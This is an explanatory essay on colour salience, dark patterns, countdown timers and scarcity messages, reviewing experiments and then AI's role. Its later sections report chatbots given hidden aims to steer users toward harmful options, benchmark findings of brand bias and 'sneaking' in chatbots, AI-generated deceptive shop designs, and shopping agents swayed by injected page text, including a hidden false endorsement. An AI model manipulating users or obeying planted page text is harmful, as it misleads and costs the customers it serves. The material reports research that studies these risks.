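### Colour as contrast and colour as meaning

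A colour can both stand out from its surroundings and convey meaning. These effects are easy to confuse because designers often use them together.

Contrast depends on the rest of the page. Milosavljevic and colleagues explain that a dark item stands out against a bright background just as well as a very bright item does against dim surroundings. The same orange button would therefore be conspicuous on a grey page and almost invisible on an orange one, so a reviewer can't judge its contrast from its colour code alone.

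What a colour means to people depends on what they have learned. Red often signals danger, and on many screens grey signals that a button doesn't work. These meanings vary with context, so the red that alarms people on a warning light can attract them on a sale sign. A colour's meaning can also counteract the effect of contrast. A single grey button among bright ones might attract the eye but still discourage people from clicking.

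If the grey on screen B's Plan 2 button only made the button less noticeable, customers would spend less time looking at Plan 2, and the drift-diffusion model would predict a modest loss of sales. But if customers take the grey to mean that Plan 2 is unavailable, they no longer think they have a choice, and looking at the button for longer won't make them more likely to pick it.

In *Evaluating Visual Nudges and User Trade-Offs for Sustainable Computing in AI Interfaces* (2026), Starke, Dauth and colleagues tested colour mainly as a way to convey meaning. They asked 93 people to imagine using a chatbot like ChatGPT to write a recipe, summarise a document or generate an image. Each person chose nine times among three ways of processing the request, which differed in speed, quality and environmental impact. About half also saw plant icons in traffic-light colours, with a green living plant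 for low impact, a yellow drooping one for moderate impact and a red dead one for high impact.

People who saw the icons chose a low-impact option in 24 percent of decisions, compared with 18 percent for those who saw only the descriptions. They also accepted low-quality output more often, in 15 percent of decisions versus 8 percent, but were no more willing to wait. Both groups mostly chose moderate-impact options.

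The icons made the information easier to take in at a glance, but people who saw them did not report thinking more about the environment. Their average agreement that they had considered it was slightly, but not significantly, lower than the other group's. Starke and colleagues describe the effect as modest. It is also hard to attribute to colour, because the icons combined colours with pictures of healthy and dying plants. The layouts differed too, with one group seeing three chatbot screens side by side and the other seeing a single picture above the options. The options were hypothetical, so nobody ended up with a worse recipe.

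In *The Role of Attention and Frames on Third-Party Punishment and Compensation Choices*, Civai, Capraro and Polonio (2025) changed how prominent a fact was without adding information. In their game, one player could take money from another, and an onlooker could spend their own money to punish the offender or compensate the victim. Some onlookers saw the players' money as digits, while others saw piles of coins, which made the offender's larger share stand out. The coins drew more attention to the offender, and onlookers then spent more on punishment. This is good evidence that presentation can affect choices people care about, although seeing a tall pile beside a short one may also have made the unfairness feel worse.

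### Mild and aggressive dark patterns

Commercial pages seldom rely on one cue. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured the combined effect of several. They told a large sample of American consumers that a company had automatically enrolled them in an identity theft protection plan, which would be free at first and then carry a monthly fee. The researchers randomly varied what people had to do to decline it.

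People in the control group could simply accept or decline. The mild version offered a preselected button marked "Accept and continue (recommended)" beside one marked "Other options". People who chose the second button then had to reject a statement about protecting their data and give a reason for declining. The aggressive version added several pages of information, with a forced wait on each, and a confusing final question.

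About 11 percent of the control group kept the plan, compared with 26 percent of the mild group and 42 percent of the aggressive group. The aggressive design also made people angry. The mild design more than doubled enrolment without doing so, which gives companies a reason to prefer mild designs.

These effects are much larger than those in the eye-tracking experiments, but they don't show how much colour or salience alone shifts choices, because even the mild version combined a default, a recommendation, loaded wording and extra steps. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested several patterns separately and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were particularly effective. All three make it harder to understand the choice or to refuse, whereas a bright button only makes one option easier to notice.

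### The dispute over average nudge effects

Researchers also disagree about how well nudges work in general. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of defaults, reminders, labels and many other changes in choice architecture. They found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is roughly equivalent to shifting a yes-or-no choice from a 50–50 split to 70–30.

Mertens and colleagues had noticed signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find nothing. Later the same year, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data to correct for this bias. They estimated an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range that included zero. An effect of that size would raise the share of people choosing the nudged option from 50 to about 52 percent. They concluded that, after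 correction, the studies provided no evidence that nudges work on average.

Maier and colleagues accepted that results varied a great deal around the corrected average and that some nudges might be effective. The average combines nudges as different as automatic pension enrolment and canteen stickers, so it can't show how a particular shade of orange affects insurance sales. Corrections for publication bias also rely on assumptions about which studies are missing. Still, the reanalysis is a good reason to distrust large effects from single small experiments, including some on colour.

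Small effects are also hard for academic researchers to detect. An experiment with one choice per person would need about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 52 percent. With only 60 people, the result could be statistically significant only if chance had exaggerated the effect. A large insurer with a million visitors a month could run the full experiment in less than a day and would have no obligation to publish the result.

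## How far countdowns and scarcity messages shift choices

A countdown draws the eye much as a flashing button does, but it also gives people information, true or false, about how long an offer will last. A message such as "only 2 left" gives similar information about stock. Both cues are common on shopping sites, but experiments provide little evidence that online countdowns make people buy more.

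### Time pressure, inferred value and expected regret

An urgency cue can work by creating time pressure. A customer who thinks they have ten minutes may compare fewer insurance plans and skip the list of exclusions. They should then choose faster and less carefully, but they won't necessarily choose the plan beside the clock. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mention that hurried buyers often choose a familiar brand, which might be a competitor's.

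People may also treat scarcity as evidence. They may assume that other customers liked a kettle that has nearly sold out, or that a very short sale means an unusually good price. If so, the cue should make people rate the product more highly or offer more for it.

Expected regret can lead customers to buy even if they think no better of the product than before. They imagine returning tomorrow to find that the price has gone up, and buy now to avoid the disappointment.

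These explanations predict different reactions when a customer discovers that the cue is false. The customer should stop inferring that the product is valuable and might infer the opposite, since a seller with a good product has less need to lie about it. Expected regret should also disappear, because the customer would lose nothing by waiting. Time pressure should mostly lift, although a ticking clock might still distract someone who knows it is meaningless. If the customer finds out only after buying, all three will already have affected the choice, and the customer may regret the purchase instead.

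### How common the cues are, and how many are false

Mathur, Acar and colleagues found 393 countdown timers on 361 of the roughly 11,000 shopping sites they crawled for *Dark Patterns at Scale*. Their software took screenshots of each of these sites every four hours for five days, and the researchers joined the screenshots into videos to see what happened when the clocks ran out. They counted a timer as deceptive if it started again with the same offer, or if it expired and the offer remained. By this test, 157 timers, or 40 percent, were deceptive. One was a 60-minute clock on the fashion site JustFab, where the offer was still available after the clock ran out.

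Low-stock messages were more common, with 632 on 581 sites, but the researchers identified only 17 as deceptive. Sixteen sites reduced the stock figure on a fixed schedule, and one generated a random number whenever the page loaded. Some of the other 615 messages may also have been false, because the researchers set aside any site whose figure stayed the same between visits. A shop that permanently displayed "only 3 left" would not have been counted as deceptive.

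Some shops get these cues from ready-made software. Mathur and colleagues traced eight of the false stock counts to third-party software, including Hurrify, a Shopify add-on. According to Deceptive Patterns' *Urgency*, Hurrify restarted the whole campaign by default when its timer reached zero. A shopkeeper who kept the default settings would therefore have shown customers a false countdown, perhaps without thinking about it.

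The European Commission's *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online* (2026) covers 314 traders that national authorities examined around Black Friday 2025. Some 18 percent used countdowns, claims of low stock or similar pressure, and more than half of those cases were misleading. The 18 percent figure isn't good evidence that use has risen since the 2019 crawl, which found a much lower rate. The authorities examined traders during the busiest sales of the year, whereas the crawler visited thousands of sites and could read only text.

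### Experiments on countdowns

Much of the older research used printed advertisements. *Temporally Designing the Consumer Experience* (Hmurovic, 2020) reviews these studies and finds that their results conflict. In one, 102 students saw an advertisement for a stereo with either a "10 Hours Only Super Sale" or a "10th Anniversary Super Sale". Those who saw the time limit were more willing to buy and less inclined to look elsewhere, as the time-pressure explanation predicts, but the differences were significant only by a lenient statistical test. In another, a time limit made a 20 percent discount more attractive to students but made a 5 percent discount less attractive. This second result fits the idea that people use the limit as evidence about the deal, since a restriction on a poor offer just annoys them.

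Hmurovic then ran 26 new studies of online promotions with more than 35,000 participants. In most of them, participants were asked to imagine shopping for a product such as a tablet computer or an air purifier, and saw the same page with or without a running timer. The table gives the combined results in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Experiments | Effect of the timer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
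| Time that seemed to be left | 12 | −0.90 | −1.00 to −0.81 |
| How scarce the product seemed | 17 | +0.10 | +0.03 to +0.17 |
| Perceived quality | 9 | −0.03 | −0.14 to +0.09 |
| Amount people would pay | 18 | −0.04 | −0.10 to +0.03 |
| Stated intention to buy | 9 | +0.01 | −0.09 to +0.12 |
| Opinion of the website | 19 | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.01 |

People clearly noticed that time was short and thought the product slightly scarcer, but they didn't think it was better and wouldn't pay more for it. Timers showing less than an hour reduced the amount people offered by 0.14 standard deviations. In the two studies where people spent real money, the share who bought was about 7 percentage points lower when they saw a time limit, but the uncertainty ranged from 17 points lower to 3 points higher.

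These results are strong evidence against the inferred-value explanation, at least for online timers. They provide weaker evidence about expected regret, which Hmurovic did not measure in the combined analysis, and about how carefully people compared products. Since Hmurovic reported every study in the series, selective publication can't explain the lack of an effect.

*The Time is Ticking* (Tiemessen, 2022) tested a false countdown timer on 245 participants, who had an imaginary work budget of $300 and chose between two office chairs that differed only in colour. With no special offer, 17 percent chose the grey chair. The share was 56 percent when the shop showed that chair as discounted, and 46 percent when a false countdown accompanied the discount. The discount had a large effect, but adding the timer made no statistically significant difference. The two discount groups had 91 and 79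 people, and the results are consistent with the timer lowering the share by up to about 25 points or raising it by up to about 5.

The timer did not significantly increase the time pressure people reported. Among those who picked the grey chair, the average score for fear of missing out was 4.44 with the timer and 3.86 with the discount alone, a difference that could also be due to chance. Nobody said they chose the chair because of the timer, and several people said they avoided it because the offer looked fake.

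Other evidence is more favourable to countdowns. *Do Countdown Timers Actually Work on Ecommerce Sites?*, a review by web agency owner Davidson, describes a 2022 meta-analysis by Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal that combined 416 results on product scarcity. Time limits raised people's intention to buy by an average of 0.34 standard deviations, roughly enough to turn an even split into 65–35. The effect was larger for products people think hard about (0.63) and almost nil for practical products (0.02). Insurance fits both descriptions, so these averages don't clearly predict how time limits would affect it.

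Davidson also reports that Luguri and Strahilevitz found no significant increase in purchases from countdown timers among 3,777 Americans.

The type of decision may explain some of the disagreement. Davidson cites an experiment by Ravi Dhar and Stephen Nowlis in which time pressure reduced the share of people who put off a difficult choice from 36 to 21 percent. When one option was clearly better, the share stayed at 22 percent. A countdown might push a customer who is torn between two plans into choosing one, but not affect a customer who already has a favourite.

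The online setting may also matter. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Online Shoppers Aren't Falling for Exploding Deals*, Cait Lamberton points out that a shopper who dislikes a store's tactics has to drive to another one, while an online shopper can leave at once. Shoppers may also have learned to recognise the trick. Hmurovic, Lamberton and Goldsmith favour this explanation in *Examining the Efficacy of Time Scarcity Marketing Promotions in Online Retail* (2023), but the four relevant experiments in Hmurovic's earlier analysis, taken together, showed no significant rise in suspicion.

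The benefits the later paper found were mainly in actions that take almost no effort. *The Decline of Limited-Time Offer Effectiveness*, an interview with the researchers (Ubal and Canayaz, 2023), gives the examples of opening an email and clicking a Facebook advertisement. A company that measures only clicks could easily conclude, perhaps wrongly, that its countdown sells products.

### Stock messages and shopping chatbots

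Some results for low-stock messages are better, though few of the experiments isolate them from other cues. In the meta-analysis that Davidson describes, they had about the same average effect as time limits. *Dark patterns in online shopping* (2022) tested several dark patterns in a hypothetical shop with one product, and each increased impulsive purchasing compared with a plain page.

In a field experiment at a real online retailer, Anindya Ghose and colleagues compared pressure messages, such as "Only x products left", with reassuring ones, such as "Check out the perfect size for you" (NYU Stern, *Only One Left at this Price!*). The pressure messages produced slightly more sales at first, but Compass Lexecon (2023) reports that the reassuring messages produced just as many after subtracting returns. Shoppers apparently returned some of the extra purchases. The pressure group combined stock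 warnings, time limits and social persuasion, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the stock warnings.

A chatbot can use the same cues in conversation. Toni (2025), in *AI Nudges in E-Commerce*, asked 220 people to choose a birthday gift for up to $50 in a simulated Shopify store. One group shopped without a chatbot. Each of the other groups had a chatbot that stressed scarcity, mentioned what other customers bought, offered time-sensitive prices, personalised its suggestions or simply helped. Toni counted a purchase as impulsive if the shopper put an item in the cart within 60 seconds.

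The scarcity chatbot had the highest rate of impulsive purchases, at 33 percent, compared with 18 percent for the social-proof chatbot. Its users were also the least satisfied, averaging 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for people with no chatbot and 4.3 for those with personalised suggestions. The chatbot with time-sensitive prices also increased purchases, and its users reported middling satisfaction.

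The groups had only about 37 people each, so the gap between 33 and 18 percent amounts to five or six shoppers. A quick choice isn't necessarily a bad one, especially when the gift is imaginary and the shopper wants to finish the task. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, and each used only one strategy. The experiment suggests that scarcity still hurries people when a chatbot mentions it, but it can't show how strongly a current assistant would affect people spending their own money.

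### When a true deadline becomes pressure

Nobody in the debates over nudging seriously defends fake countdown timers on shopping pages. People disagree more about real deadlines displayed in an alarming way, because customers need to know about the deadline but the seller may still be using it to rush them.

A deadline doesn't automatically create pressure. Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello, cited in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, make this point about experiments in which researchers limit people's time and assume they feel hurried. An hour is plenty for a purchase that takes five minutes. But if comparing two insurance plans properly takes twenty minutes, a genuine ten-minute limit puts customers under pressure even when it appears in small grey type. A three-day limit leaves ample time, so any pressure from it must come largely from the display.

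A real auction clock is the easiest case to defend. Bidders can't plan without knowing when bidding closes, and hiding the time would favour anyone who found it out. The experiments on countdowns offer little guidance on auctions because they attached timers to ordinary sales, where the same product could be sold without one. Auction clocks might still provoke rash bids. An auction house that worries about this can keep the clock but extend the bidding after a late offer, so everyone has time to respond.

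**A real deadline in flashing red** may be justified or excessive, depending on what the customer stands to lose. If a home insurance policy lapses at midnight and a storm is coming, a red warning is proportionate to the danger. The same display for the end of a £5 discount fails Noggle's test, which compares a fact's prominence with its importance. The display might still satisfy Thaler's rule against misleading nudges, provided the discount really ends. Even then, an accurate countdown can mislead. Mathur and colleagues found a "flash sale" at a mattress shop where most of the discounted products were the same from one day to the next.

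Who set the deadline, and why, also matters. A courier's 4 p.m. collection limits the shop as well as the customer, but a seller may choose a Sunday midnight deadline only to hurry people. Hmurovic, Lamberton and Goldsmith found that time limits worked better when the reason for them was outside the retailer's control, such as a customer's birthday or a change of season, though even these did not consistently outperform promotions with no limit.

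Davidson describes a 42-day test at a dog food shop that added one sentence offering free next-day delivery on orders placed before 4 p.m. The shop displayed the sentence only when it was true, and revenue rose by 27 percent without a countdown clock. This suggests that a useful deadline can increase sales when stated calmly. But the test had only 1,877 visitors, and the sentence also advertised free delivery, so the deadline may not explain the whole increase.

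To test whether flashing red adds pressure, researchers would have to show some customers a true deadline in a plain sentence and others the same deadline on a flashing red clock. Any difference in how long they searched, what they bought and what they later returned would come from the display. Hmurovic's experiments compared people who saw a timer with people who saw no deadline at all, so both the information and the display differed. They therefore can't show whether people respond to learning the deadline or to the pressure of the red clock.

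**A timer that restarts when the page reloads** is easy to detect by reloading the page and comparing the times, but its effect on choices is harder to establish. It looks like a true timer until customers check, so researchers can't use sales figures to separate the effects of the two. Tiemessen's experiment was also too small to exclude a modest effect in either direction, and an average near zero could include opposite reactions that cancel out. When Tiemessen asked participants about countdowns in general, 93 said that timers influenced them and 108 said they did not, but some of the 93 meant that they left the site. Customers who hurry lose the chance to compare plans and get nothing in return.

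## What changes when AI chooses, adapts or reads the cues

Most experiments on colour and countdowns used screens that people designed and that stayed the same for every participant. With AI, an assistant can recommend a plan as well as highlight it, and software can keep altering the screen in response to what visitors click. An AI agent can also do the shopping itself, so the customer never sees the button or the countdown.

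### Recommendations with a highlight

Unlike a bright button, an AI assistant's recommendation can give a customer a reason to choose Plan 1, because the assistant may have compared policies that the customer hasn't read. Following the recommendation is often sensible. The danger is over-reliance, which means accepting advice when it is wrong. People easily over-rely on an assistant because checking its advice takes effort, which they were trying to save by asking, and because most checks are unnecessary if the advice is usually good.

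Researchers often study over-reliance on AI in simplified tasks with a few possible answers. They have tried to reduce it by having the AI explain its advice, showing how uncertain the AI is and giving people more control over it. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) report in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that the results are mixed and often inconsistent between studies.

Highlighting Plan 1 could make over-reliance worse because it draws attention away from Plan 2, which a customer has to examine closely to catch a bad recommendation. Whether customers lose overall depends on how good the advice is.

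Suppose an assistant recommends the better of two plans to 900 of 1,000 customers and the worse one to the other 100 (the figures here are invented). With a plain button, 80 percent of each group follow the advice, so 740 people get the better plan, 720 by following good advice and 20 by rejecting bad advice. A bright button raises acceptance to 90 percent in both groups. The number who get the better plan rises to 820, but the number who follow bad advice also rises, from 80 to 90. If the assistant were right for only 400 of the 1,000, the same bright button would reduce the number who get the better plan from 440 to 420.

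When customers choose between two plans, a highlight that makes them follow good and bad advice more often, by the same amount, helps them overall only if the advice is right more than half the time. Even then, more people follow bad advice than would without the highlight. An insurer could reduce this harm by highlighting a recommendation only when the assistant is confident, provided its confidence has been a good predictor of accuracy in the past.

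To measure the effect of highlighting, researchers would have to vary it independently of the quality of the advice. The worst result would be that highlighting mainly increased acceptance of bad advice.

### How doctors used AI cues

Sivaraman and colleagues studied how AI information affects people's thinking before they accept or reject any advice. They call each piece of this information on a screen an "intelligent reasoning cue". Examples include a risk score, an unusual feature of the case or a note on how often other doctors chose a treatment. The cues differ in content, not in colour or motion.

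The researchers observed six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds. They then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while using real hospital records to plan treatment for four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each physician had an AI display for three of the patients but not for the fourth.

Mentioning a treatment made physicians more likely to consider it. For one patient, every AI display mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid from the body. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display, 12 considered giving diuretics, compared with one of the six who had no AI. Nine of the 12 then decided to give them. According to Sivaraman and colleagues, a mention could have this effect whatever information the AI gave about the treatment. An insurer's assistant might similarly influence customers just by listing an optional extra.

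Some physicians also abandoned a plan after learning that few colleagues had chosen it for similar patients. One was leaning towards stopping fluids and giving diuretics, then saw the figures and said that "pretty much nobody did that".

But the physicians often rejected what the AI suggested, and sometimes a cue made them think harder. One display flagged a patient's history of heart valve disease, a reason to be careful with fluids. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag looked for more evidence, decided the problem had resolved and concluded that the patient could tolerate more fluid. This was the opposite of what the AI would have suggested. None of the six physicians without AI chose to give that patient more than a litre.

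The study can't show how often the physicians relied on the AI too much. Only five or six of them saw each display for a given patient, and nobody knows how the patients would have fared under the new plans. All six physicians who saw a direct recommendation for the patient with excess fluid accepted it, but most of the other physicians had reached a similar view of that patient. Physicians also have the training to question what a screen shows them, while a customer who has never read an insurance policy has much less knowledge to draw on.

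### How a test for sales can end in manipulation

Many companies choose layouts by experiment, and software can run the whole process:

1. A manager sets a goal, such as getting more visitors to accept an offer.
2. The software produces several versions of the screen with different colours, sizes, wording or motion.
3. It shows each version to a random group of visitors and counts the acceptances.
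4. It keeps the version with the most acceptances and creates new variations of it.
5. It repeats the test with the new versions.

An interface can lead customers into mistakes without anyone intending it. A flashing button can start as one of hundreds of variations and be kept because more people clicked it.

| | Neutral screen | Flashing screen |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Acceptances | 100 | 140 |
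| Customers who regret accepting | 10 | 60 |
| Contented customers | 90 | 80 |

The system picks the flashing screen because it counts only acceptances. An ordinary statistical test would support that choice, since two equally effective screens would produce a gap in acceptances this large less than 1 percent of the time. But the number of satisfied customers has fallen from 90 to 80.

With flashing, the table shows 40 more buyers but 50 more regrets. The extra buyers can account for at most 40 of those regrets, so some people who would have been happy with the neutral screen must have left without buying, or bought in a hurry and regretted it.

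Subtracting regrets from acceptances would fix this, giving the neutral screen a score of 90 and the flashing one 80. But a company usually sees cancellations, not regrets. If half of the unhappy customers cancel, the company counts 5 cancellations from the neutral screen and 30 from the flashing one, so the flashing screen wins again, 110 to 95. With these figures, the system chooses the neutral screen only if more than 80 percent of unhappy customers cancel.

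The company may also test its cancellation page. A version that makes cancelling harder will reduce cancellations, which makes the flashing screen look better, so two tests that each seem reasonable can together hide the harm. A week-long test will also miss the regret of someone who discovers an exclusion a year later, when the kitchen floods.

If manipulation requires intent, it is hard to identify a manipulator here. Software that adjusts to each individual, as in Yeung's hypernudge, could go further and show flashing cues only to people who tend to respond to them. The average visitor, and perhaps the manager, would then see a page without those cues.

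### Shop pages written by AI

A company can end up with manipulative designs without testing anything, because AI models learn from existing web pages. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (2024), Krauß, McGill and colleagues asked 20 people to build a page for an imaginary shoe shop with ChatGPT. Half made a product catalogue and half a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each person then asked ChatGPT for two rounds of changes to meet a business goal, such as selling more of the shop's own shoe.

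Participants had to keep their requests neutral, so ChatGPT made the design decisions. The researchers excluded anyone who named a specific feature, such as a button or a colour, or who told ChatGPT to "force" customers to do something.

Six of the 20 first drafts contained a deceptive design. After the two rounds of changes, all 20 pages did, with an average of five each and a maximum of nine. The final pages included 17 uses of visual prominence, 11 limited-time messages, seven low-stock warnings and two countdown timers. In one conversation, ChatGPT suggested a timer or a message such as "Only a few left!" to create a fear of missing out. ChatGPT did not warn participants that the designs might harm customers, and only four participants raised concerns.

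Some of these counts are debatable. Krauß and colleagues, for example, include putting the shop's own product first, but every page has to put something first. The invented customer reviews are much harder to defend.

In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger audit without human participants writing the requests. Four AI models produced 1,080 parts of shop pages, including search panels, shopping carts and membership forms. Four trained designers found at least one deceptive design in 55.8 percent of the parts. All 72 banners advertising deals had at least one, compared with about 6 percent of the search panels.

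Giving models rules such as "Maximize sales and revenue" raised the share of parts with a deceptive design by 15.8 percentage points compared with giving no such rules. Rules about serving users, such as giving them clear feedback, lowered it by only 5.8 points. In a follow-up, asking models to incorporate human values worked better than telling them directly to reduce deceptive designs.

This result is the closest to the invented example of the flashing screen, because a general instruction to sell more led to designs that nobody had specifically requested. But the models drew on what they had already learned, while the layout software in the example found what worked from visitors' behavior.

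Colour was the most common device, used 226 times to prompt action. The designers who judged the pages also read each model's explanation of its choices. A common explanation for red buttons was that they would "create urgency or excitement to attract clicks and boost sales". Such explanations help reveal a design's purpose, but two identical red buttons could receive different verdicts if the explanations differed.

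Chen and colleagues also compared the AI-written parts with the shopping sites that Mathur and colleagues crawled in 2019. Designs that use a page's look or layout to steer people made up 63 percent of the deceptive designs from AI, but only 6 percent of those on the shopping sites. The gap probably exaggerates the difference between AI and human designers, because the 2019 crawler read only text and would have missed most tricks with colour.

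### Chatbots with a hidden aim

An AI system can also adapt what it writes to the user. Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment with 233 people (*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 2025). Some participants faced imaginary decisions about purchases, and the rest faced emotional problems such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent and rated them again.

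A neutral agent tried to help the participant. A manipulative agent had a hidden instruction to steer the participant towards a harmful option, and a third agent had a similar hidden aim plus a set of established psychological tactics.

In the purchasing decisions, about 60 percent of the choices made with either manipulative agent shifted towards a harmful option. The figure for the neutral agent was much lower, though it is 28.3 percent in the paper's results section and 35.8 percent in its abstract. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3 percent for the manipulative agent, 41.5 percent for the agent with tactics and 12.8 percent for the neutral one.

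The agent with tactics rarely used urgency, which appeared in 3.0 percent of its replies about purchases and 0.3 percent of those about emotional problems. It relied much more on making people feel good, which it did in 29.8 percent of replies about purchases and 45.8 percent of those about emotional problems. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about urgency cues, but it suggests that an AI system can steer people strongly without them.

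Giving the manipulative agent more tactics did not lead to more harmful choices. It may have made the manipulation easier to notice, since 28.9 percent of people who discussed purchases with this agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2 percent for the simpler manipulative agent. Most people in both groups still described the agent as helpful.

Sabour and colleagues studied only hypothetical choices and gave the agents their hidden aims. Their results show how such aims can affect people's choices, but not how often commercial assistants have them.

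In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) examined how chatbots behave without giving them a hidden aim. They sent 660 prompts to 14 models and had other AI models check the replies for six kinds of dark pattern. On average, 48 percent of replies contained the pattern the prompt was meant to bring out, with rates for individual models ranging from 30 to 61 percent.

The category closest to biased advice about insurance is "brand bias", in which a chatbot favours its own maker's products. It appeared in 29 percent of the relevant replies on average, but in 64 percent for GPT-4 and 1 percent for Mistral 7B. "Sneaking", in which the chatbot changes the meaning of a text when summarising or rephrasing it, appeared in 79 percent.

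Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke dark patterns, so the rates do not describe ordinary conversations. The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier. The benchmark is more useful for showing that companies can measure dark patterns in their models, and that the rates varied widely between developers.

The four studies differ in whether they test words or visual design, and in whether anyone had to choose.

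| Study | What the AI produced | What the researchers tested | Did people make choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | Chat replies | Words | Yes, hypothetical ones |
| Kran and colleagues | Chat replies | Words | No |
| Krauß and colleagues | Shop pages | Visual design and words | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Parts of shop pages | Visual design and words | No |

The evidence that AI can steer people therefore comes from conversations, and no customers used the pages in the studies showing that it produces manipulative layouts. Researchers could test whether AI-designed layouts also steer people by asking AI to design one page to increase sales and another to meet customers' needs, then letting people spend real money on both.

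### AI agents that do the shopping

When an AI agent chooses a product for someone, a nudge on the page has to influence the agent rather than the person. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe ABxLab, a tool they built to alter web pages before an agent reads them. They asked agents to compare two similar products from a simulated online shop and put the better one in the cart. On some trials, ABxLab added a sentence under one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a warning that the product was available only for the next hour.

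The researchers tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. They also had 30 people each make 50 choices between the ordinary pairs of products. For some of the models, the table shows how many percentage points the added sentences changed a product's chance of being chosen.

| Who chose | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +30.7 | +62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +37.2 | +55.9 |
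| GPT-5 | +13.4 | +53.3 |
| o3 | +7.7 | +48.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | +9.9 | Not tested |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured. Their results for nudges are less clear. With ordinary product pairs, nine of the 17 models changed their choices less than people did. Several of these relied heavily on customer ratings, so the added sentence could do little to change their choices. When the ratings and prices were equal, most of the models became far more responsive, as people do when they like two snacks about equally. GPT-4.1 Nano was an exception because it nearly always chose the product it viewed first.

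The most effective sentence described the product as a top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site. When ratings and prices were equal, all ten sentences, including the one-hour warning, had a significant average effect. The agents read the page's text and code without seeing an image of it, so the experiment tested the wording of an urgency cue but not visual cues such as a red clock.

Telling an agent about its user's preferences could largely remove the effect. The agents almost stopped responding to expert recommendations when the researchers added that the user did not trust them, but followed the recommendations almost every time when told that the user valued experts highly. Such extreme reactions could be a problem for a customer who trusts experts but also wants a lower price.

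In another shopping experiment, Halimeh and colleagues had 3,600 AI agents use a web browser to choose products in a simulated grocery shop. The agents were built from six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, for a total of 21,600 choices. The shop either displayed the products neutrally, preselected one or labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. Half of the agents used extensive step-by-step reasoning before acting, and half used none.

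| What the shop did | Chose the target product without reasoning | Chose it with extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral display | About 50% | About 50% |
| Preselected the product | 92% | 86% |
| Labelled it as highest in satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

On average, reasoning made agents somewhat less likely to accept a preselected product but slightly more likely to follow the satisfaction label. The effects differed widely between agents. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product in 48 percent of choices, about the rate expected by chance, down from 84 percent without it.

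The agents had to choose between two similar products for a user who had expressed no preference, and customer satisfaction is a sensible reason to prefer one, so following the label was not obviously a mistake. But the researchers had assigned the label at random, and the agents accepted it. A preselected box is a much weaker reason to choose a product, because it may show only what the shop wants to sell. Halimeh and colleagues did not test scarcity messages or deceptive visuals.

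An earlier undergraduate thesis, *Nudging Our Future* (Shulman, 2025), came closer to testing visual design. Shulman asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked from screenshots, to buy the best of four pencils that varied in price and rating. Over 201 runs for each cue, a "Buy Now" button almost tripled the odds that Operator would buy a pencil, and a badge about other buyers more than doubled them. A scarcity banner had no detectable effect.

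When two pencils had the same price and rating, however, Operator chose the one with the cue in 16 of 20 runs, whether the cue was a button, a badge or a scarcity banner. It also bought a pencil that cost one cent more in seven of 20 runs when that pencil had the badge, and in none when it didn't. The badge made no significant difference once the extra cost reached 50 cents.

The "Buy Now" result does not clearly show that agents respond to salience. The button also let Operator buy the pencil directly from the shop page, so the agent may have taken the shorter route. A better test would give every pencil the same button and vary only the button's colour.

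How an agent reads a page could greatly affect whether the grey button on screen B misleads it. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of dark patterns and web agents, includes a prompt with a warning about options that are "grayed out to suggest they are disabled, even if clickable". An agent that works from screenshots might assume the button is disabled, as a human customer might. An agent that reads the page's code might detect that the button works without registering its colour, but it could also pick up a false label in the code that no customer would see.

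### When only the agent sees the cue

Sellers may already be writing for AI agents. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) defines a mecha-nudge as a change in how options are presented that systematically influences AI agents without making the page materially worse for people. The definition does not require intent, so a seller can create a mecha-nudge by accident or by copying a successful competitor.

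The researchers looked for this effect in more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. An AI model decided whether to select each product, and the researchers measured, in bits, how much the listing helped a second model predict that decision. For example, if the second model gives the correct decision a probability of 50 percent before reading the listing, its uncertainty is one bit. If reading the listing raises that probability to 80 percent, the uncertainty falls to −log₂(0.8), or 0.32 bits, so the listing has supplied 0.68 bits.

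After ChatGPT's release, listings gave AI 0.143 bits more information than before, over 40 percent of the largest possible increase. A study of human readers found little or no change. These results suggest that listings have become more informative to AI, but they do not show that sellers are misleading it. The measure also rises when a listing makes it easier for an agent to reject a product, which a clearer description could do.

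A false cue raises a harder problem. Suppose an insurer adds a line to its page's code, where human visitors can't see it, falsely claiming that independent experts recommend Plan 1. A customer's AI agent reads the line and buys the plan.

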